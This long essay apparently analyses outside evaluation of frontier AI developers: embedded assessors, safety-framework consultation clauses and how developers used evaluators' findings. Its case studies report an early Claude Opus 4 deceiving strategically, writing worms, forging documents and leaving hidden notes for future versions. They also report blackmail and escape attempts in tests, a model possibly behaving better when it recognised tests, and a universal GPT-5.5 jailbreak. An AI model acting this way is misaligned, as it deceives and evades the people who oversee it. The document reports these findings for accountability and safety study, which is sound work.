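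In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. Unlike Anthropic, however, METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that Anthropic let it publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could speed up other AI developers, which is believable given the topic. Anthropic let METR disclose the redactions, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

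For an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report, under older terms that let the company veto publication altogether. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had learned much less that was worth hiding. Redactions will probably become more common as evaluators get deeper access, even when a company acts in good faith.

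#### OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors:

- Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will test the four claims about subversion and publish two reports.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, but it will publish some findings.
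- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. The two have a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing some of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

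Transluce has been unusually open about its terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an unpaid project in which OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Disagreements go first to a contact at OpenAI and can then go to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that isn't enough, Transluce can also approach the committee directly.

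Transluce has editorial control of its report, subject to redactions, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is significant because internal use is the main reason for having embedded evaluators. The committee, which oversees the company, will still get the complete, unredacted findings.

Apollo's terms limit how it can use what OpenAI employees tell its staff. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish information from these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

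The rule about conversations makes some sense, since an engineer may be mistaken or know only part of a story. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported a related restriction. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This is harder to defend, because an employee who thinks managers are ignoring a danger is unlikely to raise it under those conditions.

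Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

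The agreements are a real improvement on testing through an interface, but they don't meet Altman's pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who thinks OpenAI chose its assessors well, points out that the company presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI may still go further, since it and Transluce intend to follow this pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, though they have not settled the details.

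### The dismissals at OpenAI

Between the pledge and the agreements, OpenAI fired the three safety researchers whose open letter warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that the company had accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

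Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He says the company told him verbally, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Jasmine Wang says OpenAI told her she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. She says the company had granted her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it. Korbak, Wang and Mikita Balesni all deny any foul play in their dealings with METR.

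OpenAI says a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It called the conduct a "significant breach of trust" and said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it has not disclosed the specific violations and did not link the dismissals to METR.

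Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and what their instructions were. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone whose job is to talk to evaluators can still give them something the company wanted to withhold.

The researchers feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the following month, so the first fear has not come true. The second is harder to judge because the November terms are narrower than Altman's pledge, but there is no public evidence that the dismissals were the reason.

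### Access and evidence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) summarizes a common objection, that an evaluator may have a desk, a badge and a company laptop and still not find out whether a model is safe. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made a similar point about Anthropic's arrangement with METR, arguing that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

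At OpenAI, the outside evaluators had more transcripts than they could read and still lacked some of the most useful data. At Anthropic, METR found that much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain about that evidence, so even complete access would not have removed the uncertainty.

Apollo's proposal to test specific claims partly addresses the problem, because the evaluator has to decide in advance what would count against a claim. Transluce plans to publish the requests OpenAI refused, which should also help readers judge how far to trust Transluce's conclusions. But a reader who sees only a conclusion and a list of missing evidence still has to rely on the evaluator's judgement, which makes it more important that the evaluator is not too close to the company.

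### Evaluators who identify with their hosts

People who share an office with a company's staff for months may come to like them, adopt their assumptions and give them the benefit of the doubt. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too close to Anthropic before the arrangement began. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

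METR's record since then is mildly reassuring. Its November review disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold and stated prominently that the company had redacted most of its best evidence. Before that, Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes to their review after comments from Anthropic but kept all their conclusions. But these are only a few reports from a new arrangement, and evaluators can take years to grow close to the company that hosts them.

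Some of the proposed rules would help. If a company embeds several organisations, as the AI Evaluator Forum recommends, one that has become too friendly with the company may look lenient next to the others. Waiting periods before evaluators can join the company would make it harder for them to use an assessment to get a job there. OpenAI's protocols include both waiting periods and disclosure of conflicts. An organisation could also rotate its staff, though the assessment would lose people who have learned how the company's systems work.

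These measures don't answer Gyges' other two objections, that METR has too few staff for the task and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives. Anthropic has committed to ongoing access, so a sudden withdrawal would be embarrassing, and METR could presumably tell the public if it happened, but METR would still lose its access.

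## What "where appropriate" commits a developer to

METR works inside Anthropic because the company announced in October 2026 that it would allow this. The version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic listed as current on 2 December took effect in July and doesn't provide for this kind of access, so Anthropic could withdraw the access without breaking the policy. Much of the other outside work described so far is probably voluntary in the same way. A developer's promises are limited to a few short clauses in its safety framework, and most of those clauses contain a qualifier.

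### The current wording

Meta includes outside experts in threat-modelling exercises and in the risk assessment "where appropriate", invites them to workshops and consults them on new tests "where relevant", and involves them in red teaming for cyber, chemical and biological risks "when appropriate". Anthropic reports evaluations conducted "internally and by external parties as appropriate". According to Charnock and colleagues, Google DeepMind also uses "as appropriate" for the external evaluations in its risk assessments, and OpenAI promises to work with third parties "when available and feasible". xAI uses "may", which doesn't commit it to anything. G42 is the exception, because it promises an external audit every year.

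All of these except G42's use discretionary wording, meaning phrases that let the developer decide whether to take a step, but some are looser than others. "As appropriate" is about whether an outsider would be useful. A company that consulted nobody can say it didn't think anyone would have helped, which is very hard to disprove. Whether an evaluator is "available" is at least partly a question of fact. If a qualified evaluator had offered to test a model and OpenAI had turned it down, critics could point to the offer.

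"Feasible" gives OpenAI more discretion, because the company sets the launch date. If it decides to release a model in a week, a two-month study isn't feasible. OpenAI could therefore have met its own standard with GPT-6 Astra, even though UK AISI ran short of time and the tests were incomplete.

Some flexibility is reasonable, since a company shouldn't have to consult virologists every time it makes a small change to a coding model. But Meta's wording doesn't describe any situation in which consulting outsiders would be appropriate, so a reader can't tell whether a decision not to consult them is sensible or an excuse.

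Meta uses a much stronger word in a footnote to its workshop clause, which says that assessing certain types of catastrophic risk will "necessarily" include working with government officials, because they have the specific knowledge needed. But Meta doesn't say which risks it means. Nuclear weapons are the obvious candidate, since so much of the relevant knowledge is classified. However, Meta lists nuclear and radiological risks as "emerging" and outside its formal thresholds, and says only that it will keep talking to threat-modelling experts about whether and how to test for them. The footnote also doesn't say when officials would see a model, or what would happen if they objected to its release.

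Two other passages have no qualifier. Meta checks its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse with tests "developed in collaboration with external experts", and it uses both internal and external experts to work out what currently holds back large-scale fraud. These commitments are useful, but they are about designing tests. Meta could meet the first with a refusal test that an expert helped write two years ago, even if that expert never saw the new model.

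### Four questions to ask of a clause

How much a consultation clause commits a developer to depends on the answers to four questions:

1. What triggers the consultation?
2. Who judges whether the trigger has been met?
3. What must happen then?
4. What record lets an outsider check that it happened?

According to Meta's clause on risk assessment, the process involves "internal and, where appropriate, external experts from various disciplines". Meta doesn't define "appropriate", which is a little surprising because it sets precise triggers for testing. A 75% success rate on simple hacking challenges obliges it to run harder tests, and it starts red teaming once a model reaches certain levels of performance. But these triggers only require more testing, and Meta still decides whether anyone from outside takes part.

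The framework doesn't name anyone to judge whether outside help is appropriate. The decision presumably falls to the Director of Alignment and Risk, who is responsible for carrying out the assessment. That person has a deadline to meet and probably knows which experts are likely to be difficult.

If Meta decides to consult experts, the clause requires "engagement", which could mean a month of testing or a single phone call. The clause sets no minimum number of experts, gives them no right to see the model or the test results, and doesn't require Meta to answer them.

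Meta's public reporting is better. It publishes a preparedness report with each closed or open release, which must describe the time and resources spent on evaluations and the access given to internal and external evaluators. Meta will explain any omissions as far as it safely can. A reader should be able to find out whether an outside evaluator had the model for two days or two months. But Meta doesn't have to disclose that it consulted nobody, or explain why. The requirement covers evaluators but not advisers, so a biologist who told Meta that its threat model was wrong might not appear in the report.

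The clause commits Meta to considering whether to consult experts, and probably to nothing more. Suppose Meta hires twelve virologists for a month to assess one model and consults nobody about the next, equally capable model. Both assessments comply if someone at Meta thought each choice appropriate. An outsider who had read every document Meta published could criticise the second assessment but couldn't show that Meta had broken a promise.

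G42's audit clause is very different. It requires an external audit every year, whether or not the company thinks one would be useful. Nobody has to judge whether an audit is due, and if a year ends without one, G42 has broken its promise.

G42's commitment is firmly worded, but outsiders can check that the audit took place and judge how serious it was only if G42 publishes the auditor's name, the date and the main conclusions. Otherwise, they have to take the company's word for it, as they do with Meta.

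G42's clause also differs from Meta's because it concerns compliance with the framework. An auditor could confirm that G42 had followed every step without asking whether the biological threshold was in the right place, and a company could pass such an audit every year without speaking to a virologist. Meta's clause covers the kind of expertise that could catch a bad threshold, but it doesn't oblige Meta to seek it.

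A developer could commit to consulting people with relevant expertise whenever a clearly defined condition is met. For example, Meta could promise that whenever a model reaches Meta's "high" level for biological risk before safeguards are applied, at least two outside specialists will review the evidence, and the preparedness report will summarise their conclusions. Meta would still be free to choose the specialists and to disagree with them. The promise would add little work for a model that never reaches the threshold.

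METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written from the point of view of an imaginary developer, contains a similar clause. In the summary of the August 2025 version, independent assessment "may inform decisions". By November the summary had a stronger clause, in which the developer gives independent evaluators access to its most capable model versions for each severe risk it has identified. This includes access to the model's reasoning and to versions with minimal safeguards. The only exception is for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer".

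The imaginary developer would still judge whether the exception applied. But it would have to claim that a specific model was no more dangerous than a specific earlier one, and critics could dispute that claim with evidence. METR based much of its text on the EU's code of practice and says the text isn't a recommendation, but the text does show that such a clause takes only a sentence or two to write.

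### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

A few clauses from six companies are a small sample. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, covers twelve frameworks in full. The researchers scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, for 780 scores in total. With each score they give the passages it rests on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company that disagrees can see exactly what to dispute.

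The scores are low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54% by combining the best score that any company got on each criterion. A company with the median score could therefore triple it by copying commitments that its competitors have already made.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling | Gap (percentage points) |
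|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% | 22 |

The gap is widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. One explanation the researchers offer is that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk don't exist yet. Developers often defend vague wording by saying the science is immature. That is a good reason not to fix a numerical threshold years in advance, but a much weaker reason for a consultation clause not to say who decides whether to call in a virologist. A shortage of qualified evaluators would be a better excuse, but a company could write that into the clause.

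Some governance scores are very low. Eight of the twelve companies scored 0% for having a dedicated executive risk officer, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% each and Anthropic scored 75%. Seven of the twelve scored 0% for involving internal audit.

Scores for outside evaluation were no better. No company scored above 25% for having third parties vet its evaluation protocols, which means checking that the tests are sound before relying on the results. All twelve scored 0% for promising not to interfere with what outsiders find. An evaluator negotiating a contract in 2025 could not have cited a company's framework as an existing commitment to let unwelcome results become public.

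The study's most important limit is that it scores only companies' written commitments. A score of 0% for non-interference means that the researchers found no such commitment, not that the company had suppressed anything. A company could also score well for a promise it never kept, and OpenAI named nine outside testers for GPT-5 even though its clause is vague.

The researchers also acknowledge that many of the scores depend on judgement, and that they scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. A weak annual audit might therefore earn as much as a thorough one. Three of the researchers, Campos, Papadatos and Murray, had helped write the risk management framework that supplied the criteria. The framework draws on aviation and nuclear power, industries with decades more practice, and the researchers say that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

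The texts are still worth scoring, because OpenAI's nine testers only show what the company did for one model in 2025, under one set of commercial pressures. They don't show what it would do if a competitor were about to release something better. A written promise is most useful in that situation, but "when available and feasible" would not hold OpenAI to much. The researchers similarly think that frameworks in general may work better for helping companies improve their own practices than for helping outsiders hold them to account.

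They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. Unless a company logs its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or is backing out of a promise. Meta and Anthropic have both rewritten their frameworks since the study.

### Meta's revision

In February 2025, Meta's policy was to run threat-modelling exercises with external experts "where required". In April 2026 it changed this to "where appropriate". The new wording is weaker, because "required" suggests a need that exists whatever the company prefers. The practical difference is small, since neither version specifies who decides. But the log of main changes at the end of version 2 doesn't include this one.

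Meta also dropped its earlier promise to involve "numerous experts" in judging how much a model would help an attacker. It now asks instead whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, but it hasn't said how many experts will advise on that judgement.

But outsiders can now check much more. In version 1.1, Meta said only that it planned to keep sharing relevant information through documents such as model cards and research papers. The preparedness reports must cover a long list of items, including the access given to external evaluators. Meta also promises to justify future changes to the framework. A company that has to describe its evaluators' access publicly has some incentive to give them more, so the added disclosure probably outweighs the weaker wording.

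The discretionary clauses matter more in Version 2 because it also provides for closed releases, in which the public can use a model in Meta's products but can't download it. In 2025 Meta emphasized open release, which lets anyone download a model and test it independently, and Version 2 repeats this argument. Outside researchers can test an open model even if Meta consults nobody, although only after the release, when it is too late to take the model back. If the model is closed, they can test only what the product lets them see, and deeper access depends on what Meta considers appropriate.

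### Anthropic's revision

Anthropic replaced version 2 of its policy with a completely rewritten version 3 in February 2026. The table compares the last edition of version 2, from May 2025, with the current version 3.4.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside input while testing | "Will solicit" it from experts in relevant fields | External parties test "as appropriate" |
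| Outside comments before executives decide | "May" seek them; "likely" on high-stakes issues | "Usually" seeks them |
| What the board and the Trust receive | The decision, the report, and internal and any external feedback | The decision, the report and internal feedback |
| When they receive it | Before the company goes ahead | Promptly after approval |
| External review of the company's conclusions | No separate procedure | Required in one situation, or if the Trust asks |
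| Third-party check of procedures | About once a year | About once a year |

The commitment in the first row clearly became weaker. "We will solicit input from external experts" set no number of experts or amount of input, but Anthropic could still break that promise. A promise to seek input "as appropriate" is much harder to break.

The next row shows an improvement. Under version 2.2, Anthropic usually sought outside feedback to improve its future methods, and might not ask for it until after the decision. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive any available outside comments before they approve a risk report, so an expert who spots a serious mistake has a better chance of being heard in time.

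Under the old policy, the executives had to pass on any external feedback to the board and the Trust. The current policy requires this only for internal feedback. This may be an oversight, and the board could presumably ask for the external feedback. But as the policy stands, executives who overruled a virologist would have to tell the board only if the virologist worked for Anthropic.

Version 3.4 also no longer contains a smaller promise from version 2.2, that Anthropic's continuing assessment of its models' hacking abilities "will involve engaging with experts in cyber operations". None of version 3.4's four capability thresholds concerns cyberattacks. Anthropic still tests for these abilities, but its policy no longer obliges it to ask outside specialists about them.

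### Anthropic's commitment to external review

The biggest addition in version 3 is a procedure for external review, in which an outside organisation reads a private version of a risk report and publishes comments on it. Anthropic says only that it will "work toward a practice" of doing this, and calls it an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for such reviews. But it firmly commits to completing a review, with at least one reviewer, whenever a risk report covers "highly capable" models and is also "significantly redacted".

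A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is crossed if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also crossed if AI capabilities are advancing, or Anthropic expects them to advance, at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation, and this seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

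Twice the normal rate means two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and better algorithms together normally produce a ninefold increase a year, so doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold increase (nine times nine). Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily double the rate. Under a clarification added to the policy in July, the threshold also isn't crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow progress by a similar amount.

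GovAI calls this a very high bar, and it is also a narrow one. A model that could help a well-funded team develop a new biological weapon would cross one of Anthropic's other thresholds, but that alone would not make an external review compulsory. Anthropic has therefore not firmly committed to outside review of biological weapons risk, where outside specialists have the most to say, unless the same model can also transform AI research.

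The redaction condition is better designed. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted, so the executives can't avoid a review by denying that they removed anything important. The condition also makes sense in principle, because outside reviewers are less necessary when everyone can read the evidence. But the model must also be highly capable, and only Anthropic decides whether it is.

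The decision may soon stop being hypothetical. METR's rough estimate in November of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models is close to the policy's figure, although the two may use different baselines. Later that month the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). This alone doesn't make a review compulsory, since that also depends on how much Anthropic redacts.

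The Trust can ask for a review of all or part of any risk report, however capable the models are. This is the only trigger that the company's executives don't control at all. But the review can be private, so the public might never learn what the reviewer thought.

Once a review begins, the rules are fairly demanding. Anthropic must send the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust. It may withhold only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, so it can't withhold material just because it is sensitive. Since July it has been able to divide the report among several reviewers according to their expertise, as long as at least one of them sees each section. For example, a biologist could review the biology while someone else reviewed the evidence on automated research.

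The reviewers address whether the report contains enough information, how sound its reasoning is, where they disagree and what would reduce the risks further. They also say whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any redaction matters to a disagreement. They can't disclose confidential information, but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

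Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting the board, and the Trust has to approve them. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people and their superiors also can't be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone who works at Anthropic. The rules allow friendships, so they would not exclude many of the social ties for which Gyges criticised METR.

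Reviewers also shouldn't be teams whose "revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on" Anthropic and similar companies. METR relies on these companies for access but not for payment, so it's debatable whether it depends on them "entirely". A strict reading might rule out most organisations with enough experience to do the job.

The procedure is weakest after the review. Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days, but the policy doesn't require the company to wait for them or reply to them.

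In practice Anthropic has done more than the policy requires. It says it worked with METR on several reviews of its risk reports in the year to October 2026. This is good evidence that the company takes outside review seriously. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do if it wanted to stop an embarrassing review, because it could stop any review the policy doesn't require.

### Which scores are out of date

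Some of SaferAI's 2025 scores no longer match the current texts. Meta was one of the eight companies that scored 0% for an executive risk officer, but it now has a Director of Alignment and Risk with a long list of duties. It would probably score higher today, though perhaps below Anthropic's 75%, because the director reports to the executive who approves deployments.

Anthropic's 0% for non-interference is also out of date. Reviewers under the new procedure can publish their disagreements, and the company can't stop them on the grounds that the findings are unflattering. A strict grader might give only partial credit, since the rule covers formal reviews of risk reports but not every outside test. Anthropic might also score higher on third-party vetting, because reviewers comment on the validity of its risk assessments. But they comment after the tests are finished, and vetting a protocol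 is most useful before testing starts.

Other scores may now be too generous. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing training in some circumstances until its security was good enough. In the current version, Anthropic promises delays only in certain situations that depend on what competitors are doing, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in others. Meta's "critical" level used to mean "stop development" and now means "develop with mitigations", although Meta has also lowered the bar for reaching that level, so more models could qualify. SaferAI's criteria reward clear commitments to pause, so both companies could lose marks.

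Google DeepMind also published a new version of its framework in 2026, and OpenAI is rewriting its own. The overall scores for these four companies, including Anthropic's 34%, are therefore best read as a record of what they had promised by the end of 2025.

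## What developers do with outside findings

A developer that promises to consult outsiders promises only to listen to them. Anthropic's policy, for instance, doesn't require the company to reply to the reviewers of its risk reports. The evidence on what happens to outside advice comes from a few well-documented cases and one large study.

### Five levels of weight

The weight of a piece of advice is the effect it has on a decision. It helps to distinguish five levels:

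| Level | What happens to the advice | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Heard | Someone at the company reads it or listens to it | Often nothing |
| Answered in writing | The developer states what it changed, or why it changed nothing | The reply |
| Escalated | The board or a similar body receives it | A record of what the board received, and when |
| Condition of launch | The developer can't release the model until it has dealt with the finding | The rule, and evidence that the developer met it |
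| Able to block launch | An outsider can stop the release even if the developer disagrees | The contract or law that gives this power |

The last two levels differ in who makes the final decision. If a launch depends on fixing a jailbreak, the developer may still decide whether the fix works. An outsider with a veto makes that decision instead.

The levels describe the standing of advice, which can differ from its influence. A remark in a meeting can change an executive's mind, and a company can write a reply to advice it never seriously considered. When OpenAI's well-being council objected to adult mode, its advice was at the first level as far as the public can tell, though it may have helped to stop the project two months later. A higher level isn't always better, because an evaluator with a veto could delay a safe model or an urgent fix over a faulty test.

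### Recommendations on gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, three outside assessors, METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang, reviewed how the company had retrained the model to be dangerous. They saw an early draft of the paper and details of the training data, and had a one-hour question session with the researchers. They made 22 recommendations. In the model card, OpenAI reports acting on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent.

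METR (2025) published its own account. It had made 17 of the recommendations, and OpenAI told it that nine of these were in place, but METR's table shows eight. The difference is probably a request for clear criteria for when a model counts as "High" risk, which OpenAI lists as implemented and METR lists as partially addressed. The totals don't quite match either. METR marked six of its items as highly urgent, which leaves six highly urgent items for the other reviewers, who apparently made only five recommendations. Someone must have split or relabelled items, so "11 of 22" is best read as an approximation.

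The recommendations that OpenAI adopted improved its tests. METR was especially interested in ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures, because it was the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's earlier o3 model had not beaten the experts. If a model had passed this test too, it would have been hard to justify keeping it out of the High category. After the review, OpenAI added training data with deliberate errors in the procedures and reran its models on a corrected version of the test. It also added a test based on 52 unpublished procedures from scientists' own laboratories. Gpt-oss still scored below the expert baselines on both tests, so the outside advice strengthened the evidence for OpenAI's conclusion but didn't change it.

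OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting three of the most urgent recommendations. One was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI replied that this would leave a major gap. METR wanted more work on the same test, so OpenAI could hardly have followed everyone's advice, and it isn't reasonable to expect a developer to adopt all 22 recommendations. OpenAI later wrote that it had given reasons for everything it didn't adopt. METR confirms that it received reasons for its own recommendations, but OpenAI has made its reasons public for only three of the 11 rejections.

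METR and OpenAI never settled the question of thresholds. METR asked what score would make a model High risk, and OpenAI replied that it reaches this judgement through "a holistic process". When METR raised the point again after publication, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them, the reasons for them or the procedure it had followed to register them. METR's account of this exchange also went through OpenAI's approval process. The one material cut OpenAI asked for was a comparison of the published paper with an earlier draft on these same criteria. METR says the cut didn't alter its conclusions.

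OpenAI had also limited what the reviewers could recommend. Proposals had to be about drawing out or testing dangerous capabilities, relate to catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea, which was arguably the most important question because OpenAI can't take back a model that people have downloaded.

On the scale, this advice was answered in writing, though only partly in public. It also went to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which is an internal group, not a board. OpenAI's paper on the experiments, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), lists the results among the factors in the decision to release. The reviewers therefore influenced some of the evidence behind that decision but had no say in making it.

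### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research gave Anthropic much blunter advice in 2025. Anthropic had hired it to test an early version of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that this version engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. In some tests the model tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forged legal documents, or left hidden notes for future versions of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed and that the model wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but still advised against deploying the model "either internally or externally".

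Anthropic printed this advice in the model's system card, with a reply. Its own staff had seen much the same behaviour, and they thought most of it happened because the early version was far too willing to obey harmful system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model. Most of Apollo's tests used system prompts that told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". Anthropic then discovered that it had accidentally left out the only training dataset with harmful system prompts. It didn't think this was the whole explanation, and it made several kinds of changes to the training.

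The changes seem to have worked in at least one of Anthropic's own tests. Early versions of the model almost always followed a system prompt to sell sham medical products through an advice app. The final version did so about as rarely as previous Claude models.

However, Anthropic released the final model without any results from Apollo's tests on it. Anthropic concluded from its own similar scenarios that the model now behaved "roughly in line with other deployed models". Elsewhere in the card, it reports that Opus 4 used blackmail more often than earlier models in a scenario that left it few alternatives. The model also still largely had a tendency to continue escape attempts already under way, because Anthropic had addressed this only very late in training. These situations were extreme and artificial, but the results make Anthropic's conclusion harder to accept without an outside check.

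A commenter on *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found it strange that Anthropic hadn't hired Apollo again for the final version, but thought it far worse that other companies neither admitted such risks nor took reasonable measures against them. Both points seem fair. Apollo had already built the tests, so running them again would presumably have taken fairly little work.

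Anthropic answered this advice in writing and in unusual detail. The advice looks a little like a condition of launch, because Anthropic didn't release the version that Apollo had warned about. But Anthropic alone decided that its repairs were good enough, and it didn't address the advice against internal use in its reply. It is hard to tell how much difference Apollo made, because Anthropic had noticed the problem itself. An outside warning is still useful, since it is harder for a company to play down a problem that someone else has described.

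### METR and Anthropic's risk reports

Later that year, Anthropic gave METR the different task of checking an argument. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of the company's deployed models contributing to a catastrophe through their own actions. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

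For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR's evaluators read unredacted drafts, interviewed key employees and had Anthropic complete a checklist of assumptions. They agreed with the report's main conclusion. Their main disagreement was over whether Opus 4 could misbehave "instinctually", without first writing down reasoning that a monitor could catch. They thought this unlikely but possible, which slightly reduced their confidence.

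Anthropic revised the report while METR was reviewing it. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones, and the final version listed nine minor and three significant. Some issues in the final version were new, so Anthropic must have resolved more than 11. None was "critical", METR's term for an issue serious enough to put the main conclusion in doubt.

METR's questions also revealed that Anthropic staff had misunderstood one another about whether training might discourage models from revealing harmful plans in their written reasoning. Anthropic acknowledged that this became clear only when METR asked, and that working with METR had sped up some changes in its practices. Discovering the misunderstanding was probably the most useful result of the review, though a count of resolved issues would not include it. METR acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's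 statements on trust, and that a developer determined to game such a review could do so.

By 2026 these reviews were becoming routine. METR (2026) reports that, for the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and showed METR five passages removed from the public version. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it worried that the model might have behaved better in Anthropic's tests because it recognised them as tests. It had also noticed some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, and suspected there was more. Anthropic revised the report, and METR reviewed the new version.

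METR (2026) says it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been public for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but it only exists after a launch, so a reviewer who had to approve the model beforehand would have had a weaker case for doing so.

In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey on whether its models could automate research had wrongly counted a missing answer as a negative one (METR, 2026). METR thought the survey was weak evidence anyway, partly because so few people had taken part. Based on the report alone, METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, but other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, made up for what the report lacked. A second version of the review takes account of changes METR expected Anthropic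 to make, and METR says this version contains no complaints about how the company presents the evidence.

Developers at least answered all of this advice, mostly by changing the reports. Following it couldn't have been a condition of launch, because the models were already in use.

### A jailbreak in GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5 is the clearest case in 2026 of government testing leading to a change in a safeguard. Experts at UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, which is one attack that works on many different requests. According to OpenAI, it got the model to produce prohibited content across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied, even when the model was working as an agent over many steps. The testers used OpenAI's Codex to build software that kept applying the jailbreak whenever the safeguards blocked them.

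This problem apparently led OpenAI to change GPT-5.5's safeguards in April. The change is as close as any of these cases comes to a condition of launch, although UK AISI, which had found the problem, couldn't properly test the repaired version.

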